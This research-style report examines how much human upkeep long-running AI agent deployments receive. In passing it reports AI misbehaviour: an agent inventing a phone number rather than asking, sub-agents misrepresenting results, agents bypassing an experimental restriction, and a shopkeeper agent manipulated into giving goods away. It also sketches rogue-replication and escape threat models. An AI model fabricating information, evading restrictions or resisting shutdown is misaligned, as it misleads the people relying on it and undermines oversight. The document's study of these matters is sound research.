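# Human upkeep behind long-running AI agent deployments

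## Long-running agent deployments and the question of who keeps them running

A long-running agent deployment is an experiment or business in which a language model repeatedly uses tools such as a browser, email or a command line to do real tasks involving real people, money or accounts, for days or longer. Several have run in public since 2024, including a shop, a set of radio stations and a group of agents sharing a chat room. Their operators (the people or organisations that launch an agent and can change or stop it) usually present them as tests of what AI does by itself. They also report doing a fair amount of work to keep the deployments running.

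In the AI Village, for example, Sage, the charity behind the AI Digest website, gives more than 15 agents a computer each, a shared group chat and a goal such as organising an event. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that Sage closed the chat to the public so that it could observe the agents' "fully autonomous efforts". He also mentions that staff sometimes have to pause the Village to fix its software. Sage disclosed the pauses, but a reader who remembers only the phrase "fully autonomous" will credit the agents with work that people did.

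Upkeep is human work after launch that keeps an agent running, equipped or on task, such as restarting a crashed program, paying for the model or reminding the agent of its goal. Work done before launch is setup, which raises different questions. To judge how autonomous an agent was during a deployment, one needs to know how much upkeep it received, and that requires some understanding of how these systems work.

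### How an agent runs for months

A language model takes in text, and often images, returns text, and then does nothing until the next request. Turning it into an agent requires more software, called the scaffold, which supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and schedule. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared for the Australian government, use "harness" for the part that turns the model's output into actions and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. In ordinary use, either word can mean all of this software. On their account, the result is an agent because it runs in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome.

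In the AI Village, each turn of that loop begins when the scaffold sends the model a prompt. The prompt starts with Sage's description of the agent's situation and tools, followed by the agent's saved notes, then the latest chat messages and the agent's recent actions. The model replies in a fixed format, specifying a tool and how to use it, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the chat. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and puts it into a new prompt. An agent's whole run, even if it lasts months, is a series of these short exchanges.

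A model's context window limits how much it can take in at once, and hours of clicks and screenshots would fill it. So after every 40 actions or so, the Village scaffold prompts the agent to add to its notes whatever it chooses to keep. The agent then starts a fresh session with those notes in view. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them. The shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* also had note-taking tools, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window.

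An agent therefore remembers from one month to the next mostly what it wrote down and kept through each rewrite. Village agents can also query a search tool, in which another AI reads the old transcripts, but they must first realise that something is missing. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes delete the mention of its Twitter account from its notes and never tweet again.

Something also has to start the loop. The Village runs on weekdays from 10am to 2pm Pacific time, or 20 hours a week. A year on that schedule is about 1,040 hours per agent, equal to about 43 days of continuous running, so calendar time can greatly overstate how long a deployment has run. Agent-hours (one agent running for one hour) are a better unit, and 15 agents on this schedule run for a total of 300 agent-hours a week.

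Any part of this machinery can fail, either halting the run or letting it carry on badly. Halts are easier to notice. A run can halt because a tool breaks, the money for computing runs out (the Village costs roughly $10,000 a month), or the company that made a model shuts it down, which has removed agents from the Village. The model can also get the format of its own replies wrong. Sage gives Google's Gemini agents a standing instruction never to make more than one tool call at a time, because they kept doing so.

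Drift is harder to see because the agent keeps running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, trace much of it to the way agents condition on their own earlier output. A small mistake near the start becomes part of the input to everything after it. Written memory probably makes this worse, since an error in the notes remains after the session that produced it ends. The Project Vend agent's notes, for instance, recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

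People can correct drift with a message. Village staff typically send one message to launch the week's goal and perhaps one to four more to steer, which is very few for 300 agent-hours. But a single message can redirect a whole week's work, so the count alone is a weaker measure of human influence than it seems. Staff also often let the agents wander off the goal to see how far they go.

### The deployments

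Six deployments, or families of them, make up most of the public record:

- **Truth Terminal (2024):** a language model posting to its own account on X, launched by Andy Ayrey.
- **Project Vend (2025):** Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, at first for about a month, in partnership with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs.
- **The AI Village (from April 2025):** agents built on models from competing companies pursue a series of goals together; it began with four agents.
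- **Andon FM (from December 2025):** four radio stations, each run by a different company's model with $20 to start, as described in Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026).
- **Moltbook and OpenClaw agents (early 2026):** OpenClaw is open-source software for running one's own agent, and Moltbook is a social network on which such agents post.
- **Andon Market (April 2026):** a San Francisco store whose AI manager, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

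Andon Labs had a hand in three of the six, so one small company's habits of disclosure weigh heavily on what anyone can know.

### Why upkeep matters

Whether an agent needs human upkeep matters commercially. Anthropic describes the economic usefulness of models as constrained by their ability to work continuously for days or weeks without human intervention. If an AI shop manager needs an engineer on call, that changes both the product and its price.

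Writers already describe these deployments as though no engineer were involved. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* presents Andon FM as showing "what happens when AI operates without human guidance for extended periods". Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* describes the founders of Andon Market as "free to sit back and observe". Among researchers, Qu and colleagues similarly introduce OpenClaw as already pursuing long-term objectives with minimal human intervention.

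*My pitch for the AI Village*, a 2025 fundraising post, calls the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what autonomous agents can do in the real world. Its author, a donor who had also suggested the project to Sage, asks for money partly because the Village "needs full-time human engineers" to maintain its infrastructure and add features. At the time, it had three such engineers for four agents running two hours a day. That ratio overstates the upkeep, perhaps by a lot, since the engineers spent some of their time building new things, but the Village still needed people to maintain it.

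The other reason is a worry about safety. Reid and colleagues use the term rogue replication for what happens when one or a few agents can copy themselves, acquire computing power and evade attempts to shut them down. The result is a self-sustaining population that outlives its task and keeps running without authorisation from any principal, meaning anyone on whose behalf an agent acts. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models had passed a 60% success rate on simplified versions of the necessary tasks by summer 2025, compared with under 5% for the best model of early 2023. They did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. Those results are now more than a year old, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating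 AI is coming soon. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI systems have already broken into and out of computer systems, and describes full escape as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". An escaped agent would have no cooperative operator to restart it, renew its accounts or point out that it had misread its instructions, so a public deployment is evidence for this worry only to the extent that the agent could have managed without such help.

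### Three claims that often run together

"The AI runs the shop" can mean that the agent made the decisions, that it ran without interruption, or that it could have continued without people. Each can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

When operators say that an agent runs a business without humans, they mostly seem to mean that no human makes the decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". Andon Market still has two full-time human workers, who are formally employed by Andon Labs. Here, an agent "decided" something if the model's output determined what happened and no person chose first, which need not imply anything about the agent's inner life. The natural evidence would be a log of who chose each consequential action and who could have blocked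 it.

A reader on the forum Hacker News asked Andon Market for roughly that log. Andon Market responded with *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the store's thirteenth day. It lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules as decisions made without prior human approval. This is plausible, but the post gives only a handful of examples, and a language model's account of its own operation is weak evidence, as the imaginary security meeting in Project Vend suggests. In the AI Village, the claim about decisions needs a different qualification, because staff usually set the goal and an agent needs their approval before it contacts a real person who has not written to it first.

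Whether an agent's loop runs without interruption can be checked against a record of stops, faults and restarts, and has little to do with decisions. A web server can run untouched for a year without deciding anything, and an agent that makes every choice in a shop could still need a restart each morning. Luna's post shows the difference, since it mentions unapproved orders and also a broken checkout tool, which Luna referred to its human "Board" because "I can't work around broken infrastructure".

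Binksmith describes the Village's agents as among the longest-running continuous AI agents. Their memory is continuous, carrying over nights, weekends and changes of goal, but the agents are active for 20 of the 168 hours in a week. The scheduled gaps aren't failures, but they give staff 148 hours a week in which they could make repairs without interrupting the agents.

Whether an agent could have continued without people is the hardest claim to establish, because it concerns something that did not happen. It is also the one that matters for rogue replication. Qu and colleagues argue that today's agents typically depend on computing power and tools that a human operator provides, and that an agent in this position is trivial to stop: someone ends the process or revokes its credentials. To pay its own way, an agent would need expected revenue over some period to cover its operating costs over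 the same period:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $R$ is revenue, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is the total cost of outside tools, servers, storage, transaction fees, failed attempts, and running the model. Even if an agent meets this condition, one that depends on a single host, or on an account that requires a verified identity, will stop when somebody closes that host or account.

The AI Village and Andon Market both depend on their operators. Sage provides the Village's computers, Google and GitHub accounts, and monthly budget. Andon Market's founders signed the store's lease. In its post, Luna says the real question is whether it owns the outcomes, and says that it does, but if the store fails, the founders or their company will presumably owe the remaining rent.

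None of this shows that the agents needed all the help they got. When someone restarts a stalled agent after ten minutes, the restart may have saved the run, or the agent may have been about to recover by itself. The record looks the same in both cases. Better evidence comes from periods when help was late or absent, and from tests that deliberately remove the operator.

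## Deciding which kinds of human help count

Whether an agent went a period without help depends on what counts as help. Different kinds of upkeep point to different weaknesses, and sometimes to no weakness in the agent at all. The table below lists seven kinds, with setup shown separately. An intervention is one identifiable act of upkeep.

| Kind | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Any work before launch | Creating the agent's email account |
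| Repair | Restart a crashed agent, or fix its computer, tools or scaffold | Pausing the AI Village to fix its software |
| Reprovisioning | Renew or add accounts, credentials, money, machines or model access | Topping up the budget that pays for the model |
| Re-prompting | Send a new goal, a reminder, a correction or a nudge | Telling an agent to return to the week's goal |
| Redesign | Change the standing instructions, tools, memory system or underlying model during the run | Adding a rule against a recurring error to the agent's prompt |
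| Approval | Make a decision that the agent has to wait for | Allowing an AI Village agent to email a stranger |
| Rescue | Undo or halt something the agent has got itself into | Cancelling an order for goods the shop cannot sell |
| Physical and legal work | Do tasks that need a body or a legal person | Stocking a shop's shelves |

Similar acts can count as different kinds of help depending on whether they happen before or after launch. Signing a lease before a store opens is setup, but signing its renewal is legal work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) rehearsed a run before launching an app-publishing experiment in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An operator who does this will probably log fewer repairs than one who doesn't, even if the agents are identical, so the record needs a separate entry for setup.

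A single act can also belong to several kinds. Someone who restarts a crashed agent with a new line in its prompt has made both a repair and a redesign, which should be recorded as one intervention with two labels. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that one intervention can otherwise count as safety, training data and evidence of autonomy all at once. The paper also notes that people may take over from a machine less often while spending more effort on corrections, audits and approvals. Similarly, if a shop's operator stops sending reminders and writes them into the agent's instructions instead, re-prompting would fall, but the agent might be no more independent than before.

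### A published count, sorted again

*MatHarness* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do research in computational materials science, gives an unusually detailed list of human help. In its case study, the agents spent several weeks investigating how a chemical reaction moves zinc atoms towards or away from a copper surface. They made 13,679 tool calls, and the paper lists 16 human interventions.

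One of the 16 was the original research question, which is setup. The other 15 were upkeep: nine approvals, two changes of goal (re-prompting), and four technical corrections or constraints. Those four are mostly redesign because they became standing procedures for the agents.

The paper divides the total differently:

$$H = H_{\text{cap}} + H_{\text{run}}$$

Here $H_{\text{cap}}$ is one-time work that makes the system more capable, such as the technical corrections, and $H_{\text{run}}$ is the help that every run needs, such as setting the question and approving major choices. *MatHarness* treats only $H_{\text{run}}$ as the real measure of autonomy and describes the fixes as setup work, on the grounds that a fix doesn't have to be repeated once it is in the procedures.

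Leaving out one-time fixes seems reasonable for someone who plans to run the same system many times, but it leaves too much human help uncounted when judging one long deployment. People made the fixes after launch, when the agents had run into trouble. An agent that runs for months may keep running into new faults, so people could end up making "one-time" fixes every week.

Credit for a fix can be hard to assign, as one of these cases shows. A calculation repeatedly tried to resume from a damaged file, exited at once and restarted, all while occupying a processor. Checking only that the processor was busy would have missed the fault. The paper credits the system with tracing the fault, but a few sentences later it refers to "a one-time human diagnosis". A useful log would record who noticed the problem, who diagnosed it and who fixed it.

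Narrower definitions produce much smaller counts. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps in which the human is in control, and measures its intensity as the ratio of human steps to agent steps. This suits a browsing assistant whose user can take over the mouse. But the operator of an agent that runs a shop could replace the model, double the budget and rewrite the prompt without taking any steps for the agent, and the measured intensity would be zero.

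### Three tests for an intervention

The kind of upkeep describes what a person did. Judging how much it matters takes three further questions:

- **Necessity:** Would the run have stopped or failed without it?
- **Ability:** Could the agent have done it itself, given the access?
- **Source:** Did the need come from the agent's failing, from a rule set by law, a platform or the operator, or from a fault in the experiment?

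It is easiest to tell that help was necessary when something has a deadline. For example, the run stops if nobody pays for the model. Whether a reminder or a restart was necessary will often be unknown, although it helps to know how long the agent had been stuck, whether it was still trying and whether it had recovered from similar trouble before. Stopping and failing also need separate entries, because an agent that drifts from its task can fail while it is still running.

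The ability test includes the words "given the access" because operators often withhold access on purpose. An agent with no payment card can't renew a web address, but with a card it might need only a few clicks. Restarts are harder to classify because a crashed program can't do anything, however capable its model. But a capable agent with control of its own server might install a watchdog (a small program that restarts another one when it stops) in advance. The test for a restart is therefore whether the agent could have arranged for it beforehand.

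Kapoor and colleagues set a precedent for the source test by sorting the five interventions in their experiment into platform rules, infrastructure faults and limitations of the agent. They classed a scaffold crash as an infrastructure fault, but noted that this was a judgment call. The classification depends partly on what "the agent" includes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word for the whole software system, which would make the crash the agent's failure. Here the agent is the model acting through its tools, so the crash is a fault in the experiment's infrastructure. The distinction would probably not matter to a business that had bought the system.

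Human help counts even when the agent did nothing wrong. If a website requires proof of a human identity, it would be unfair to mark down the agent's skill, but an agent without an operator could not continue. The source of an intervention therefore matters most for claims about capability, and much less for claims that an agent ran, or could have run, without people.

Human help is the strongest evidence against an agent's autonomy when the help was necessary, the agent's own mistake created the need for it, and the agent could not have fixed the problem itself even with access. A required signature on a decision the agent had already made well is much weaker evidence.

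### Hard cases

Suppose an operator has to sign off on every purchase and has never refused one. If the agent cannot buy anything without the signature, each signature is an approval, and its source is the operator's rule. Whether the agent made the decision depends on what the person did before signing. A record with no refusals could come from a reviewer who reads every request and finds nothing wrong, or from one who clicks without reading. Feng and colleagues warn of such rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on autonomy for AI systems that build and attack software, would not count an operator who fails its conditions as oversight.

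A meaningless approval seems to take little credit away from the agent when the claim is about who made the decisions. It still belongs in the log, because the agent had to wait for someone to be available. Refusals, edits and the time between request and answer are better evidence of real review than the number of approvals. *MatHarness* records no refusals among its nine approvals, but in one of them a person chose which research proposal to pursue, which was a substantive decision. Safety assessments should also discount routine approvals because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs only a simple approval to make money poses similar risks to one that makes money alone.

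An employee hired by the agent does physical work that the agent couldn't do however much access it had. The agent can still be the manager, just as someone who can't cut hair can own a salon. If the agent chose the employee, gives the instructions and pays the wages from the shop's takings, the employee's ordinary work should be recorded as physical work that the agent obtained for itself. The operator's contribution, such as Andon Labs' role as formal employer at Andon Market, should be recorded separately. If an employee reboots the shop's computer, that counts as repair, and if they point out that the agent has scheduled nobody for Saturday, that counts as re-prompting, whoever pays the employee.

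When a provider retires a model, the operator must replace it or lose the agent. The replacement counts as redesign, but the provider's rule forces it, so it doesn't reflect a failing in the agent. It may still be the biggest change anyone makes during the run. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the maximum autonomy at which an agent may operate, and they would require renewal after changes to the agent's technical specifications, which include the model. Similar caution makes sense here, so the record should list the agents before and after the swap as two agents that share a name and some notes. Any unattended run (a stretch in which no human intervenes) ends at the swap. If the operator chose a much stronger model, some of any later improvement is due to that choice.

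Many long-running agents also depend on an automatic message that wakes them or tells them to keep going. OpenClaw sends one every 30 minutes by default, or 48 a day, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Because a person wrote the mechanism but doesn't send the messages, only the work of adding it counts as human help. That work is setup if the mechanism was there at launch, or one redesign in the third week if the operator added it then because the agent kept stopping.

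The content of human messages matters more than their number. Someone who writes "continue" gives the agent almost no guidance, whereas someone who writes "check that today's sales match the bank balance" is doing part of a manager's job. Reliance on a timer is weak evidence that an agent depends on people, because an agent that could copy itself could presumably copy the timer too.

Input from customers and viewers is harder to classify because an agent that serves the public is supposed to listen to them. A request for a different brand of crisps is part of running a shop. Telling an agent that it has posted the same message for an hour corrects the agent's own operation, so it is re-prompting, but it should be listed separately from the operator's help. Outsiders don't always help. Kapoor and colleagues recount that Wall Street Journal staff got a later version of the Project Vend shopkeeper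 to give away its products. Advice that an operator's employee posts from a customer account, or asks a viewer to post, counts as the operator's intervention.

When an agent seeks help from another agent on its own, there is no human intervention. When a person asks one agent to assist another, the request is re-prompting, but the helper's hours of work are not human upkeep. The content of the request also matters, because a person who says "tell it that the file is in the wrong folder" has already made the diagnosis, while one who says "see what's wrong with the website" leaves it to the helper.

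Feng and colleagues would score this situation differently because they count other AI agents as users. They would rate an agent that needs another agent's approval as less autonomous, even if no person is watching. That is useful for assessing one agent in isolation, but for a group such as the AI Village, it is more informative to ask whether the group as a whole needed people.

### What the published autonomy levels leave out

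Several frameworks already grade the autonomy of AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their tradition back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The same tradition includes the levels used for self-driving cars. Most of these scales describe how people and machines divide decisions and tasks, so they are hard to apply to upkeep. For example, it is unclear how to grade an agent that makes every decision in a shop but stays down after a crash until somebody restarts it.

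The framework from Feng and colleagues, which TrustX adopts, has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. ("Operator" here means a user who directs the agent's work, not the organisation that launched it.) At level 4, the user steps in only to resolve blockers, such as a failure that stops the work, a missing password or an action that needs sign-off. At level 5, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

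The shop agent is therefore at level 4, as are an agent that needs one signature a year and one that needs a new password every morning. The level combines repair, reprovisioning and approval, which a reader of these deployments needs to tell apart. Level 5 is also very strict, excluding any agent whose operator can send it instructions, even in a month when the operator sends none.

Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, it tries again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This method is sensible and comes closer to the necessity test than a simple count does. But it is designed around help that the agent requests, and a crashed agent can't request help.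 Short tasks would also tend to miss a fault that occurs once every three weeks.

Mirsky's 2025 scale runs from L0 to L5. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email, run commands and manage files, describes an L2 agent as one that carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An L3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a human. If the shop agent gets stuck and waits silently, it would seem to fall short of L3, even if it makes all the decisions. It has a better claim to L3 if it warns someone that its server is running out of memory. Asking for help can raise an agent's level on Mirsky's scale, even though an agent that needs that help can't reach level 5 on Feng's.

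Other scales would mostly overlook the crash:

- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe autonomy in terms of acting without external direction or control. A restart is arguably neither, so the shop agent would presumably rank high.
- Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, tie higher levels to less input from users and less code from developers. The shop agent needs little input. Read literally, though, their scale might move it down if a developer cured its crashes by writing a watchdog program.
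- Morris and colleagues' 2023 scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside Feng's, has human and AI as equal collaborators at level 3. The shop agent would be somewhere above that, because it doesn't coordinate its choices with anyone.
- Zeigler's three levels from 1990, which *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) revives, reserve the top level for a system that can develop its own objectives. The shop agent would miss it if its operator had set the goal of making a profit, and restarts would have nothing to do with it.

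*Builder, Defender, Breaker* avoids some of the trouble by setting a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of work, instead of giving the whole system one grade. Under this approach, the shop agent could have a high level for buying stock and a low one for recovering from faults.

An older distinction fits the case better than any of these levels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, the capability to take care of oneself. The shop agent has a lot of self-directedness and not much self-sufficiency. NASA's early Mars rovers had the opposite problem. They had advanced capabilities for acting alone, but a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have been so expensive.

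Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that a single ordered scale can't work because a machine can be high on one quality and low on the other in the same situation. Researchers still distinguish between the two qualities. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts both for AI agents, but its experiments vary only self-directedness.

In this scheme, re-prompting and approval mainly limit an agent's self-directedness, while repair, reprovisioning and rescue are mainly evidence about its self-sufficiency. Redesign can affect both, and physical and legal work may affect neither if the agent arranges it. Two deployments with ten interventions each could therefore differ greatly in autonomy, and a single autonomy level would not show how they differ.

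### Ghost work and pseudo-AI

People have worked behind supposedly automatic services for years. *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'* (Solon, 2018) described start-ups that found it cheaper and easier to have humans act like robots than to build machines that act like humans. The researcher Mary Gray told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review that such labour arguably becomes "ghost work" when the proposition is that no humans are involved. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) distinguishes people who prepare data for AI, people who verify its output and people who impersonate it. Most upkeep isn't impersonation, because someone who restarts an agent doesn't do its job in its name. Approvals are closer to verification, like the work of human operators at Julie Desk, a French email-scheduling service, who checked every reply before it went out. The comparison is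 weakest on concealment, because the operators of the public deployments have disclosed much of their help. Tubaro and colleagues note a precedent for this openness in Amazon, which was always upfront about the people behind its Mechanical Turk service. But disclosure can be selective. *Lifting the curtain* (2021) finds that companies selling AI services regularly hide human labour when they can keep it backstage, and reveal it when they need the client to take part. An agent's operator also chooses what to publish, so a candid FAQ is good evidence of the help it mentions but poor evidence that there was no other help. Gray's definition also depends on what the audience hears, so workers at a shop that a headline describes as "run completely" by AI count as ghost workers even if the operator has named them all.

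## Finding and counting interventions

Only the operator can see all the upkeep a deployment receives. Anyone else has to piece it together from several kinds of records, most of which the operator also controls.

### Where the evidence is

The operator's own report is usually the best place to start. Staff know what they did and have little reason to invent help they never gave, so an admission of help is fairly trustworthy. It may be hard to find, though, because headlines and summaries mostly cover what the agent achieved, while restarts and logins tend to end up in footnotes, appendices and limitations sections. A reader who wants to judge the agent's autonomy should probably read those parts first.

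Other writers lose details when they summarise these reports. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten experiments with long-running agents and gave each a short label for the human role. They labelled five "setup-only", including the AI Village. But Binksmith explains that Village staff send steering messages, approve emails to strangers and pause the agents to fix software. A one-word label is too short to describe upkeep. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the omission, because one of the survey's co-authors is at AI Digest, which publishes the Village.

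An FAQ or "how it works" page mostly describes usual practice rather than individual interventions. Binksmith's figure of one to four steering messages a week helps estimate a typical rate, but readers can't use it to identify any weeks that needed far more.

Released logs are more detailed than any report, and readers can find things in them that the operator missed, but the logs are very long. *Transect* (2026), which presents software for reading such logs, gives the example of a single run in which an agent tried to write a research paper. The run generated 13 million tokens (words or fragments of words), 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to sub-agents, so someone who followed only the main agent would miss most of the text.

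A log of the agent's actions also tends to leave out what people did while the agent was off. A crash and restart may appear only as a gap between two timestamps. If someone adds a line to the prompt, the only sign of it may be a change in the agent's behaviour, unless the log includes the full prompt.

Agents can sometimes interfere with the record as well. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents bypassed an experimental restriction while doing their assigned tasks. An effect that had looked statistically significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from outside the agents' reach. An agent with administrator rights over its own machine could similarly delete a log stored there, perhaps only to free disk space.

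Public chat records, such as the AI Village's, show what people told the agents but not the repairs they made elsewhere. Gaps between posts can reveal outages on accounts whose operators publish little else, although a gap has many possible causes. Employees, customers and visiting journalists sometimes describe help that the operator did not report, especially physical work. But each of them sees only a small part of the deployment and probably remembers a funny failure better than a routine restart.

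The agent's own statements are the weakest evidence. Agents sometimes invent events, such as the imaginary security meeting in Project Vend, and they often lack the relevant facts. An agent may have no way to find out that someone restarted it overnight and edited its prompt. Agents can be unreliable even about work they have just done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found five instances of sub-agents hallucinating or misrepresenting results, all of which the supervising agent caught. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test that grades agents on the records they leave behind rather than on what they write. An agent's claim to have worked for a month without help should also be checked against records.

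### A worked example: CRUX #1

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project run by researchers from universities, government and non-profits. It conducts what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers judge the result largely by reading the logs. Benchmarks, by contrast, score agents automatically on many tightly specified tasks.

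In the first CRUX experiment, an agent (Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw) had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team gave it extensive control of a virtual Mac, along with Gmail, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Preparation took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The team also did two dry runs that stopped short of Apple's submission system.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple took ten days to approve it. The run cost about $1,000. About $25 of that went on development and submission, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes.

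Kapoor and colleagues announced the result in an April 2026 blog post. In the summary, they mention two errors by the agent, one of which required manual intervention. In a footnote, they report a total of five interventions, which the table below classifies.

| What people did | Kind | Source of the need | Could the agent have done it, given the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted OpenClaw's daemon (its background program) after a crash | Repair | Fault in the infrastructure | Perhaps, by installing a watchdog beforehand |
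| Dealt with a security dialog, such as two-factor authentication, that Apple prevents software from clicking | Reprovisioning | Apple's rule | Yes |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Reprovisioning | Apple's rule, probably | Yes |
| Approved the app's public release | Approval | Apple's rule and the team's own | Yes |
| Reminded the agent that it already had credentials | Re-prompting | The agent's failing | Yes |

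The list is less certain than it looks in the table. The footnote mentions the login separately, but in the paper that followed in May, Kapoor and colleagues name only three kinds of event for the four interventions they don't attribute to the agent: the crash, the approval and Apple's block on simulated clicks. The login was probably a second encounter with that block, but it could also be part of the credentials episode.

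That episode is the clearest case of the agent needing help through its own fault. While waiting for Apple's decision, it could not find credentials that the team had already provided, and it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its memory, then regained access another way, by finding a key to Apple's system in the expected place on its own machine. It was therefore able to get access itself, but had lost track of what it had. It is less clear whether the reminder was necessary. The agent had already submitted the app, and Apple's reviewers would presumably have carried on regardless, but the agent needed access to learn their decision.

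During the dry runs, the agent had granted itself permissions on the Mac by taking screenshots and simulating mouse clicks. It could not do the same with the two-factor dialogs, because Apple deliberately prevents software from clicking their buttons.

Without a restart, the crash would have ended the run. The team checked on the agent once a day, so it might have been down for most of a day before anyone noticed. According to the paper on science gateways, harness failures can be mistaken for model failures, which supports the decision not to blame Claude for the crash.

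### How the count changes with the rule

Several defensible rules give different totals for this one run:

| What the rule counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Help needed because of the agent's own failing | 1 |
| The same, plus repairs to the infrastructure | 2 |
| Every intervention the team reported after launch | 5 |
| The same, plus help the agent should have asked for | 6 |
| Reported interventions plus daily checks by the team | About 15 |

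The extra item in the total of six is a plausible phone number that the agent made up for Apple's review form instead of asking the team. Nobody intervened because nobody noticed until a later review of the logs, and the app passed Apple's review. Counting only interventions would make it look as if the agent had handled this step successfully on its own.

The team may have encouraged the invention by telling the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for human input would count against it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this framing might have led the agent to minimise visible requests for help. If operators reward agents for making few requests, some agents will probably guess instead of asking.

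The rows also leave out the automatic wake-up messages, which were sent every five minutes, or about 2,880 times over the ten days of waiting.

Which total to use depends on the claim. CRUX wanted to know whether agents were close to being able to publish apps by themselves, as an early warning about spam, so a headline count of one seems fair. The paper's abstract also describes it as a single "avoidable" intervention. For the claim that the agent ran for ten days without people, the relevant total is five, which shows that the claim is false.

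### A second CRUX experiment

CRUX #2, which Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026, was a much harder test. It gave two agents, both Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, the central research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for computing, and eventually six days to write its own paper. The original papers' authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

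Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions. They patched a bug in OpenClaw that was crashing the agents' sessions, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The patch was both a repair and a redesign. The extension and the rewrite request were both re-prompting, and the extension also gave the agents more time.

Three is a reasonable count of the team's decisions. Each decision affected both agents, so counting by agent would give six. The team also mentions providing credentials and setting up the repository as logistical help, but does not count either among the three. Both were probably part of setup, and a dated log would show whether they were.

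The patch shows how a small count of interventions can hide a lot of help. Whenever the bug occurred, the patched software started a fresh session, briefly told the agent what had gone wrong and directed it to its saved work. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. If a person had done this by hand, the record would list 19 repairs instead of one, even though the agents would have needed help just as often.

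Software can take over nudging in the same way. To check their results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, an outer loop had another model review the draft and then restarted the agent. As another example of agents leaving time unused, they cite a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test of agents that train small models. The note discloses that GPT-5.5 was "manually prompted to continue each time it stopped" early. The loop and the person did much the same job, but only the person's messages would count as human interventions.

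### Units, and what each one hides

Dividing interventions by agent-hours helps compare deployments of different lengths, but the rate doesn't show what the agents produced or why they needed help. CRUX #1 ran for about 240 hours with five interventions, or about one every 48 hours. The two agents in CRUX #2 ran for a combined total of nearly 288 hours with six interventions, which is about the same rate. Yet CRUX #1 produced a published app and CRUX #2 produced two rejected papers, and the reasons for the help had little in common.

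Time spent waiting also lowers this rate. Building the app took 45 minutes, about 0.3% of CRUX #1's running time. If Apple had approved the app after one day, with the same five interventions, the rate would have been about one every five hours, even though the agent was the same. Counting each sub-agent as a separate agent lowers the rate too, because it adds many more agent-hours.

Human minutes per agent-day is a better measure of effort, and probably the most useful one for a business working out what an agent costs to run. In CRUX #1, the eight hours of setup average 48 minutes a day over the ten days. If each of the five interventions took ten minutes, which is only a guess, upkeep would add another five minutes a day. Including setup would therefore raise the total about tenfold, from 5 to 53 minutes a day.

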